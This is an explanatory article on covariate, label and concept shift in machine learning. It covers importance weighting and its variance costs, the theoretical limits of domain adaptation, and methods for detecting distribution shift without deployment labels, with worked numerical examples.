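# Covariate Shift and Dataset Shift as a Safety Problem in AI

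## What covariate shift is and how it differs from other dataset shifts

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. Covariate shift is the special case in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Writers on AI safety usually use "distributional shift" to mean dataset shift in general. Dataset shift matters because a test score measures a model's errors on only one mix of cases, and the model can make many more errors on another.

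Textbook methods assume that training examples and later cases are drawn from the same probability distribution p(x, y), where x is the input and y is the right answer. If that holds, a model's error on held-out training data is a fair estimate of its error in use. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), the first book on the subject, lets the two distributions differ. Below, p0 is the training distribution and p* is the deployment distribution.

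### The main types of shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. Dataset shift is any difference between p0(x, y) and p*(x, y). The narrower terms are defined by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead (y) from recent smoking habits (x). A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with a given habit, so the old prediction for each habit still holds.

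In label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. In Storkey's spam filter example, spam and ordinary mail each keep their typical vocabulary, but the share of spam in the inbox goes up.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. After such a change, an applicant with the same income and record may pose a different risk.

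Researchers have not always used these terms consistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found six other names for dataset shift in the literature, and a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), the opposite of the usual meaning. Their own definition of concept shift is stricter than the one above, since it requires p(x) to stay fixed. They set aside cases in which p(x) and p(y|x) both change because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve.

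Shifts that change both p(x) and p(y|x) are probably not rare. Storkey suspects that the most common form of dataset shift is "source component shift", in which the data come from several sources and the proportion from each source changes. For instance, a retailer may buy the same product from several factories and change how much it buys from each. If nobody records which factory made each item, a change in the proportions will usually change both p(x) and p(y|x).

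### Where the term comes from

The term covariate shift comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), a statistics paper on how to weight training examples when the chosen family of models is too simple. Shimodaira recalls in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues that he invented the term for the paper's title. Years later, a colleague at a Tokyo workshop asked him why it was called that, and he realized that the title had failed to indicate the context.

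In the same comment Shimodaira describes covariate shift as only a special form of selection bias, which statisticians had studied for a long time. A line of algebra shows why. Let v = 1 mark the cases that enter the training sample. Then

p0(y|x) = p(y|x) · p(v=1|x, y) / p(v=1|x)

If selection depends only on x, the result is covariate shift, in which the training data have the wrong mix of inputs but the right p(y|x). If selection also depends on y, as when a street survey about health misses people who are too ill to walk, p(y|x) in the training data is wrong too.

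Machine learning researchers took up the topic at a workshop at the 2006 NIPS conference, one of the field's main annual meetings. The workshop's organisers edited the 2009 book.

### Why the direction of cause matters

The definition of covariate shift does not say when to expect p(y|x) to stay the same. Storkey's answer is that it should when x causes y, because changing how often each x occurs does not change the mechanism that leads from x to y. For example, smoking causes cancer, and a cancer that develops five years from now cannot cause someone to smoke today, so a smoking ban changes p(x) but not p(y|x).

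If y causes x, this reasoning fails. Whether a message is spam determines which words it contains, so the stable factor is p(x|y). The filter's prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

This formula includes p(y), the share of mail that is spam. Suppose a word occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail. If one message in five is spam, a message with that word is spam with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.016), or about 71%. If 70% of the mail is spam, the probability is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.006), or about 96%. The change in p(y) therefore changes p(y|x), even though the word is as common as before within spam and within ordinary mail.

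Storkey also warns that good results in a stable setting are no evidence that a model of p(y|x) will still perform well after a shift. Without a shift, such a model can perform well whether x causes y or y causes x.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues include the direction of cause in their definitions, so covariate shift can occur only where x causes y. They give credit card fraud as an example, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis, y usually causes x, because the disease produces the symptoms. On this view, a clinic that sees more cases of a disease in winter faces label shift, even though its staff first notice a change in patients' symptoms.

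The causal reading gives a reason to expect p(y|x) to stay stable, but it does not guarantee it. Even in the smoking example, p(y|x) could change because of passive smoking, which Storkey mentions in a footnote and then sets aside. After a ban, a light smoker also breathes in less of other people's smoke, so the risk that goes with the same personal habit may fall.

### The same change under two names

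In this example, x leaves out secondhand smoke, which causes cancer. More generally, the same change in the world can count as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which variables x includes.

In a hypothetical example, the five-year risk of a disease among smokers is 1% for the young and 10% for the old, in both training and deployment. Half of the smokers in the training data are old, compared with 80% in deployment. If x records both smoking and age, this is covariate shift, because only the mix of people differs. If x records only smoking, this is concept shift, because the average risk for a smoker rises from 5.5% in training to 8.2% in deployment. In that second case, the distribution of x is unchanged if the share of smokers is the same in both populations.

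With z for the missing variable, the general relation is

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z|x)

Leaving z out is harmless if p(z|x) stays the same, or if y does not depend on z given x. Otherwise, a shift in z changes p(y|x).

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model that was trained on real data from West Virginia, with educational attainment left out of x, and then applied to Maryland. The paper's diagnostic method attributed a substantial part of the performance loss to a change in p(y|x). An analyst who guesses that the omission caused this change can remove it by adding education to x.

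Two hospitals may leave different entries blank in their records. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that the difference between the hospitals becomes a covariate shift if x also includes an indicator of whether each entry is missing. The proof requires that the gaps occur at random or depend only on entries that are always complete.

For language models, adding the missing variable is often impossible. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish missing information that was never in the text, such as facts about the writer, from information that is lost when the model turns the text into a list of numbers, called its representation. Standard corrections use only the representation, so they assume that p(y|x) stays the same when x is the representation. This is a much stronger assumption than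 that p(y|x) stays the same when x is the full text and its circumstances.

Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error. Their starting point is a standard estimate of a model's average loss in deployment. It combines importance weights (the ratio of an input's deployment probability to its training probability) with a second model that predicts the loss. The omitted variables can throw this estimate off by at most

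ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

Developers can estimate the last two terms from data. σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and ν² is the average squared importance weight. The other three terms describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D is how much they would add to the variation in the weights, and ρ is how closely these two effects are correlated. The available data do not determine these three terms, so developers have to assume values for them, which they can base on, for example, the effect of hiding some known variables.

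The main experiment used MATH, a set of competition problems, as the training distribution and altered versions of those problems as the deployment distribution. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data probably included MATH. One altered set changed only surface details such as the numbers, while the other, harder set changed the logic of the solution. The standard estimate was too optimistic on both sets, especially the harder one. Lin and colleagues also computed the estimate with representations from older and simpler models. With most of these, ν² was close to 1 on the harder set, meaning that the weights were nearly all equal and the representations barely distinguished the new problems from the old.

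The firmest result here is that the standard estimate is optimistic. Lin and colleagues measured the strength of the omitted variables by raising the unknown product ρ · C_Y · C_D until the bound matched GPT-4.1's true score, so the match doesn't test the bound.

Their training experiments come closer to a test. The first trained on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and deployed on reviews of office products, using artificial labels so that the strength of the omitted variables was known. Training against the worst case within the bound beat the standard correction, and the advantage grew with that strength. On two datasets with real labels, the method also helped at first as the assumed product increased, but then did harm. The best value was about 0.8 for sentences whose writers had intended different emotions, and about 0.06 for hate speech on two similar websites. A developer without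 deployment labels would have had to choose the value in advance.

### Inputs that training never covered

Even with a complete list of variables, the covariate shift assumption needs a limit on the possible labelling rules. Shai Ben-David, in a comment at the end of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls it "practically vacuous" without one. Realistic tasks have far more possible inputs than examples, so the same input will hardly ever appear in both samples, and almost any labels are compatible with the assumption. Suppose that every training input has the label 1 and every deployment input has the label 0. A single fixed rule can produce both if it assigns 1 to the region where the training inputs lie and 0 to the region where the deployment inputs lie. p(y|x) is then the same in training and deployment, but the training data are of no use for predicting the deployment labels.

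Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, made the point precise. In their setting a learning algorithm receives labelled examples from p0 and unlabelled inputs from p*. It succeeds if, with high probability, its error in deployment comes close to that of the best rule in a fixed family H. Besides covariate shift, they consider two other assumptions:

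- Closeness: p0(x) and p*(x) give similar probabilities to every region on which two rules in H disagree.
- A good joint rule: some single rule in H has a low error in both training and deployment.

One of their examples places points at small equal steps along a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points, all with label 1. H contains the threshold rules, which assign 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions. Closeness holds to any desired degree because the steps can be made arbitrarily small. H also contains a perfect rule for each distribution separately, but the threshold that fits the training data is wrong on practically every deployment input.

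The two theorems generalise this. Adding either a good joint rule or closeness alone to covariate shift is not enough for success. In both cases, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling rule meets the assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

The proof uses two labelling rules that agree on every training input and give opposite labels to every deployment input. The algorithm receives the same training data whichever rule is true. The deployment errors of any classifier it produces add up to 1 across the two rules, so the error is at least 1/2 under one of them. Close input distributions and a single rule that predicts well on both together suffice without the covariate shift assumption, as Ben-David and others had shown in 2006. These worst-case results limit what anyone can guarantee, but they do not show how often real tasks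 go wrong.

### What the assumption needs

The proof depends on deployment inputs that never occur in training. One way to rule out such inputs is to require overlap, meaning that every input possible in deployment must also have a positive probability in training. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that without overlap the definitions also fail. Where p0(x) is zero, p0(y|x) can take any value, so asking whether it has changed makes no sense.

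Their alternative is to pair each deployment input with nearby training inputs and compare the labels across the pairs. In the example of the odd and even points, neighbours have opposite labels, so this measure would show a very large concept shift, whereas under the usual definition the change is pure covariate shift. The alternative seems closer to what a user would want to know, but computing it requires labelled data from deployment.

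Even a positive training probability may not be enough. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing points a very small training weight would restore overlap in their examples, but the failures would remain. An input with a training probability of one in a million appears, on average, once in a million examples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

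The other way is to restrict the family of labelling rules. Ben-David suggests assuming that some linear function approximates the labels well. If the true relation is a straight line, examples with x between 0 and 1 are enough to find its value at x = 10, so overlap is unnecessary. But the restriction has to be true, and the training data have to single out one rule within the family. A threshold rule fails the second condition when all training labels are 0, because the cut-off could lie anywhere below the lowest training input. The first condition is harder to check, since the examples that would reveal a wrong family may lie where there are no training data.

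## Importance weighting and its limits

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the weight w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x), so that inputs more common in deployment than in training count for more. Developers can use the weights to estimate how an existing model will perform in deployment or to train a new one. In both cases, they need labels only for the training data, plus unlabelled deployment inputs to estimate w.

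### Why the weights work

Let L(x, y) be a model's loss on input x when the right answer is y, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The expected loss in deployment, summed over all x and y, is

E*[L] = Σ p*(x) p*(y|x) L(x, y)

Under covariate shift p*(y|x) equals p0(y|x), so one can replace the other. Overlap then allows multiplying and dividing by p0(x):

E*[L] = Σ p0(x) · [p*(x)/p0(x)] · p0(y|x) L(x, y) = E0[w(x) L(x, y)]

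E* and E0 are averages over the deployment and training distributions, respectively. The right-hand side requires labels only from the training distribution. For a fixed model and a known w, the average of w · L over held-out training examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss.

Suppose a model receives two kinds of input:

| Input | Share in training | Share in deployment | Weight | Error rate |
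|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 50% | 5/9 | 2% |
| Rare | 10% | 50% | 5 | 30% |

The error rate on the training distribution is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. In deployment it is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, more than three times as high. The weighted training error is 0.9 × 5/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 30%, which is also 16%.

The calculation depends on p(y|x) staying the same. If the correct labels for rare inputs also changed, so that the model got half of them wrong, the true deployment error would be 26%. The weighted estimate would still be 16%, because all its labels come from the training data.

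### When weights improve a trained model

A developer can also train a model by minimising the weighted loss, but whether this helps depends on the family of models. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2], and the deployment inputs are spread evenly over [1, 2]. The weight is then 2 on [1, 2] and 0 on [0, 1].

Without weights, the developer's best straight-line fit is 2x − 2/3, which has a mean squared error in deployment of 4/45, or about 0.089. With weights, the best fit is 3x − 13/6, and its deployment error is 1/180, one-sixteenth as large. No line can follow the curve everywhere, so the weights determine where the line fits well. A quadratic model can match the curve exactly, with or without weights.

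The weighted line is less accurate outside the expected deployment range. On [0, 1], its mean squared error is about 1.34, compared with 0.089 for the unweighted line. If the developer has misjudged p* and some deployment inputs fall in that interval, the weighted model will do worse on them than the unweighted one.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira proved that the best weights for a large enough sample are p*(x)/p0(x) if the model is misspecified, meaning that no member of the model family matches the true relation. If some member does match, equal weights are best in large samples, because the weighted and unweighted fits both approach the right answer but the unweighted fit varies less from sample to sample.

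For moderate samples, Shimodaira proposed weighting by w(x)^λ, with λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), as a compromise. Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira give an example in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. They fit a line to 100 noisy points from the curve y = x³ − x, with training inputs centred on 0.5 and deployment inputs centred on 0. To choose λ, they add a penalty for variance to the weighted training loss. As λ rises, the loss falls and the penalty grows, and the sum is smallest at λ = 0.56.

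### Are weights needed if the model is flexible enough?

Contributors to the same book disagreed about how much these results matter. Storkey argues that weighting offers a computational benefit but not a fundamental modelling one. On this view, the weighted line in the example above is a different model, a line for [1, 2] only. A developer who can use a more flexible model can fit all the data and ignore the shift. Storkey's example is the Gaussian process, which fits flexible curves and reports its uncertainty. Giving some of its training points less weight would only increase that uncertainty.

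Masashi Sugiyama, one of the book's editors, accepts that a sufficiently complex model needs no weights in the final fit, but replies that very complex models have high variance. Developers therefore have to compare models of different complexity, some of which will be misspecified. Under covariate shift, ordinary validation gives biased error estimates for the misspecified models, so developers need weights to compare the candidates even if they fit the chosen model without them.

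Of the two lines fitted to y = x², the unweighted one has an error of 0.089 on validation data from the whole of [0, 2], and the weighted one has an error of about 0.67. Someone would need to use weighted validation to choose the weighted line, which is 16 times better in deployment, because ordinary validation would lead them to reject it.

Arthur Gretton, who developed a method for estimating the weights, reports that in his experience, the differences between weighted and unweighted training were fairly small with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, and weighting did not always perform better. He saw larger benefits when researchers deliberately chose a model simpler than the data would support. They may do this because they want to interpret the model, or because they have few examples with many variables, as in brain imaging.

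Storkey mostly addresses how to fit a model that is already adequate, while Sugiyama addresses how to find one. Sugiyama's problem is closer to the one developers face, since nobody knows in advance which model family contains the true relation. Shimodaira similarly observes that models in molecular evolution research are always considerably misspecified relative to the amount of data.

### The cost in variance

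Even when the weights are exactly right, they make estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this loss. Suppose the loss has the same variance σ² at every input. A weighted average over n training examples, divided by the total weight, has a variance of about σ² E0[w²]/n. An ordinary average over m labelled deployment examples has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equally precise when

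m = n / E0[w²]

In the example with routine and rare inputs, E0[w²] = 0.9 × (5/9)² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78, so the effective sample size is 36% of n. If rare inputs make up only 1% of the training data but half of the deployment data, their weight rises to 50 and the effective sample size falls to about 4% of n.

This formula can make the weighted estimate look more precise than it is. It does so in the example because the losses vary most on rare inputs, which also have the largest weights. With 1,000 held-out training examples, the weighted estimate of the 16% error rate has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 1,000 labelled deployment examples. If rare inputs make up 1% of the training data, the standard error is about 8.6 points, because the estimate depends mainly on about ten examples.

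The effective sample size falls very quickly as the shift grows. Let the training distribution p0 be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the deployment distribution p* be normal with mean 3 and the same variance. Then the weight is w(x) = exp(3x − 9/2), and E0[w²] = e⁹, or about 8,100. A million training examples are then about as informative as 123 deployment examples.

Many small shifts can increase E0[w²] as much as one large shift. If x has 100 independent coordinates and each mean moves by only 0.3, E0[w²] is again e⁹, because the exponent is the sum of the squared shifts (100 × 0.09 = 9). A change this small would be hard to notice in any single coordinate. This is a serious problem for images and text, whose inputs have thousands of dimensions.

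Much of this loss of effective sample size may be avoidable if only a few coordinates affect y. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that a shift in an irrelevant coordinate changes the weights and can increase the variance, even though the shift doesn't matter for prediction. If only one of the 100 coordinates affects y, weighting by that coordinate alone gives E0[w²] = e^0.09, or about 1.09, and the effective sample size is 91% of n.

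Their method learns a short representation of x from the training labels, estimates the weights as a function of that representation, then trains a weighted model on it. In a controlled comparison of four variants across six datasets, it had the highest average accuracy. The representation has to keep everything in x that helps predict y. Otherwise the method has the omitted-variable problem that Lin and colleagues studied in language models.

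A partial correction also reduces the variance. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit linear models with many values of λ and average them instead of choosing one value. They prove that if the model is misspecified, their average is asymptotically as good as the best possible average of those fits. If the model is correct, a suitable penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit as the sample grows.

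Zhang and colleagues also predicted the weight of babies born in the United States in 2024, using models trained on 50 to 200 birth records from 2016. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at each of the four sample sizes, and one version of their averaging method did best. But the differences were very small. With 200 records, the mean squared errors of full weighting and no weighting differed by about 0.0001 squared kilograms.

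### Estimating the weights

In practice developers have to estimate w from two sets of inputs. Estimating p*(x) and p0(x) separately and dividing one by the other works badly when x has many dimensions, and small errors in the denominator can produce huge errors in the ratio. Most methods therefore avoid estimating the two separately.

One approach trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Suppose there are n0 training inputs and n* deployment inputs, and let c(x) be the probability that an input x from the combined set came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

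w(x) = (n0/n*) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With samples of equal size, c = 0.5 gives a weight of 1 and c = 0.9 gives a weight of 9. The weight is very sensitive to c near 1, where c = 0.98 gives 49 and c = 0.99 gives 99. Small errors in the classifier therefore matter most for the examples that already have the most influence.

Direct ratio estimation instead fits a function to w itself. Kernel mean matching, developed by Gretton and others, chooses weights so that the weighted training inputs and the deployment inputs have similar averages across a large set of features.

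Theoretical analyses of these methods often assume that w has an upper limit, but this can fail even in simple cases. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and deployment inputs have density −log(x). The weight then grows without limit as x approaches 0, but the shift is still mild, since E0[w²] is only 2.

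Their solution is to compare p* with a mixture of the two distributions:

φ(x) = p*(x) / [(1 − α) p0(x) + α p*(x)]

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. φ cannot exceed 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate. Liu and colleagues estimate φ, cap the estimate slightly below 1/α, and convert it back into an estimate of w. They prove that the resulting predictions converge to the true relation at close to the best possible rate if the unlabelled samples grow fast enough relative to the labelled sample and w is not too extreme. In a finite sample, the cap still gives too little weight to the inputs most under-represented in the training data.

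### Importance weighting in deep networks

The results on misspecified models apply to models that must make some errors, but large neural networks can often fit every training label. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether importance weights still matter for such networks.

In their main experiment, they trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and recorded the share of test images each network labelled as dogs. Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear relation to them. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning.

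L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters to prevent overfitting, restored some of the importance weights' influence. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, switches off random units during training and did not have this effect. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result unsatisfying because the size of the correction then depends on the L2 penalty, an unrelated setting that nobody knows how to choose for this purpose. Removing examples of one class from the training data did clearly change the predictions.

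These experiments are limited as evidence about covariate shift because their weights depended on the class, not the input, and so corrected for label shift. The effect of the weights also faded slowly. BERT needed more than 100 passes over the training data before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights, whereas developers usually fine-tune it for three or four.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading mathematically. Let m be the margin of an example, which is positive if the network classifies it correctly and larger if the network is more confident. With the usual losses for classification, the loss on an example with a large margin is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

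w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin, or about 5.5 when w is 256. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up the parameters, so the margins grow without limit and a fixed difference of 5.5 becomes negligible.

Xu and colleagues proved that when a straight boundary can separate the training classes, a linear model approaches the maximum-margin boundary during training, whatever the weights. This boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The weights affect only how quickly the model approaches it. The guaranteed rate is very slow, with the remaining distance shrinking in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so the weights can still matter when training stops early. L2 regularisation counteracts the weights' loss of influence because it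 stops the parameters from growing without limit.

Under Shimodaira's result for correct models, the fit approaches the true relation as the sample grows. But a network that fits every label in a finite sample can still be wrong about new inputs, and the weights no longer influence which inputs it gets wrong. This fading therefore differs from Storkey's case, in which a flexible model needs no weights. It does not affect weighted evaluation, because the weighting identity holds for any trained network tested on held-out data.

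Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that importance weights lose their influence because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the usual loss with one that falls more slowly as the margin m grows, roughly as 1/m^α for some α > 0. A weight w then has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α). This factor is constant, so the weight's influence doesn't fade as the margins grow.

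They analysed a case in which one class is much rarer in training than in deployment. The maximum-margin boundary had a test error of at least 1/8, while the new loss with suitable weights brought the error close to zero in large samples. In experiments with neural networks, their weighted loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss. However, the weights in their proof were roughly the cube of the ratio between the class sizes, far larger than the weighting identity prescribes. The new loss makes the weights matter again, but developers can no longer use the identity to choose them.

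Few later studies test importance weighting under covariate shift itself. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiments on cats and dogs with similar results and added a test of separating animals from vehicles. The proportions of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks differed between training and testing. Weighting made almost no difference, but this result is weak evidence because even a network trained without any shift scored only about 50%, no better than guessing. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports a more informative result for models that learn a new task from examples in their input. Reweighting the training tasks brought small gains, mainly under large shifts, and almost none for one family of distributions.

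Other researchers have changed how the weights enter training. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) limits how far the weighted data can move from the original data, so that the weights do not concentrate on a few examples. It then improves the existing model by boosting, which adds corrections for the model's remaining errors. Boosting the existing model worked better than training a new one with the weights.

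*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that re-estimates the weights throughout training. The original method solves a full matching problem for every small batch of examples. The new version reduces this computation and matches or exceeds the accuracy of earlier weighting methods. Its weights are ratios of the joint probabilities p*(x, y) and p0(x, y), so they can also correct for concept shift, but estimating such ratios generally requires some labelled examples from deployment.

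## Detecting a shift without labels

Developers can correct for a shift only if they know about it, and they often have to detect it before they have any labels from deployment. A lender, for example, may not learn whether a borrower has defaulted until months after making the loan. In the meantime, the model's errors can be silent failures, which neither the model nor its monitoring signals.

Monitoring methods try to answer three different questions:

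- Has the distribution of inputs changed? A two-sample test answers this for a batch of inputs.
- Is this one input unlike the training data? This is the question of out-of-distribution detection.
- Has the model's performance fallen? If a shift has lowered it, the shift is harmful.

The answers can differ. In the earlier example with routine and rare inputs, the error rate rises from 4.8% to 16% because rare inputs become five times as common. A test on a large batch would detect this change, but a check on single inputs would not, because both kinds of input already occurred in training.

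### Testing a batch of inputs

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that p0(x) and p*(x) are the same. It rejects the hypothesis if the old and new samples differ more than chance would plausibly explain. Such tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, which is a problem for images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways around it. Their main procedure has three steps:

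1. Compress each input into a few numbers. Principal components analysis, for instance, finds the directions in which the data vary most.
2. Compare the two samples on each number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the share of each sample that lies below a cut-off, and takes the largest difference between these shares over all cut-offs.
3. Control false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so one of the ten must give a p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance) below 0.5%.

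Compressing each image to a few numbers can hide a shift. If two kinds of image produce the same numbers, the test cannot detect that one kind has replaced the other. Rabanser and colleagues thought such cases very unlikely unless someone constructs them on purpose.

The model's own outputs can serve as the compressed version of the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, then in January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so its inputs must have changed.

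Under label shift, this test can detect any change in p(y). Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If a share π of all patients is ill, the share it flags is

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π

The model flags 17% of patients if one in ten is ill, and 31% if three in ten are. Any change in the proportion of patients who are ill changes the proportion flagged, unless the model flags ill and healthy patients equally often. Lipton and colleagues proved a version of this result for any number of classes. The proof assumes that p(x|y) stays the same. Under other shifts, the outputs may look the same even though the inputs have changed.

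Another variant trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as when estimating importance weights. The developer trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time, and 61 correct answers out of 100 would be significant at the 5% level. The developer can also look at the inputs it most confidently labels as new to help find out what has changed.

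### How well the tests work

Rabanser and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated ten shifts, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing images of one class, and varied the share of images affected. The best method overall applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the class probabilities from an image classifier. These are some of the detection rates at the 5% level:

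| Method and shifts | 10 new images | 200 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, all shifts | 19% | 51% | 79% |
| Class probabilities, large shifts | 32% | 83% | 100% |
| Class probabilities, small shifts | 0% | 18% | 54% |
| Old-versus-new classifier, all shifts | 1% | 28% | 67% |

Even with 10,000 images, the best method missed about one in five shifts. These figures are a historical baseline for small images with artificial changes, and are of little use for predicting rates on other data. Most of the simulated shifts altered the images themselves, so the results do show that testing a classifier's outputs can work well for shifts other than label shift.

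In two further cases, the tests detected a harmless shift. One involved COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used angles from 0° to 175° as the old data and from 180° to 355° as the new data. The classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones.

The tests also found a shift between MNIST's own training and test images, which researchers had assumed were split at random. Many of the images that stood out were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference was barely visible and did not lower accuracy. A tiny p-value means only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough data a test will detect differences too small to matter.

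Large shifts can also be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examined a model that classifies tumours in tissue images. Images from two outside sites differed greatly from the original data, but performance fell substantially at only one site. According to the paper, a shift does harm when it moves inputs towards the boundary between two classes. A different scanner or stain can change every image without moving it towards that boundary.

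Some newer monitors therefore combine a test for shift with a signal of harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, adds monitors for harmful content and for the model's risk of error. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, found benign shifts in data on income and hospital readmissions. It proposes estimating the drop in accuracy directly and using the shift test only as confirmation.

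### Checking single inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors compute the score from an already trained classifier. Some use the classifier's confidence, and others use the distance between its internal features for the input and those for the training data.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures what it should. Low confidence means that the classifier is unsure which of its known classes fits, which can also happen with an ordinary but ambiguous photograph. A classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs may also confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane has a feature that the classifier uses to tell the animals apart.

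Detecting a shift by measuring distance between features can fail when the classifier didn't need to learn the features that set the new inputs apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training didn't require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs, and its features for the two largely overlapped. A distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models, ensembles and training on examples of unusual inputs did not remove the underlying problem.

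Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would not reliably detect dataset shift. It could flag a rare input that came from the training distribution and miss a change in how often familiar inputs appear.

### Why inputs cannot test the covariate shift assumption

All these methods use only the inputs and quantities computed from them, so they cannot check whether p(y|x) has stayed the same. For example, a classifier that decides which posts break a platform's rules could receive exactly the same posts in two different worlds. One topic makes up 20% of the posts. In world A, the rules are the same as in training. In world B, the platform has reversed its rule for that topic, banning the posts it used to allow and allowing those it used to ban.

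Every test on the inputs gives the same result in both worlds, however many unlabelled posts it uses. So does every test on the classifier's outputs, confidence or features, because these depend only on the inputs. But the classifier's accuracy differs. If it is right about 90% of posts on every topic in world A, its accuracy in world B is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, because the labels are reversed for the topic that makes up 20% of posts. If it is always right about that topic in world A, it is always wrong about it in world B, and its overall accuracy is 20 points lower there.

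*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved more generally that even someone who knows the training distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p*(y|x), the distribution of labels given inputs in deployment. Covariate shift with overlap and label shift are both such assumptions, but they can give different accuracies for the same data.

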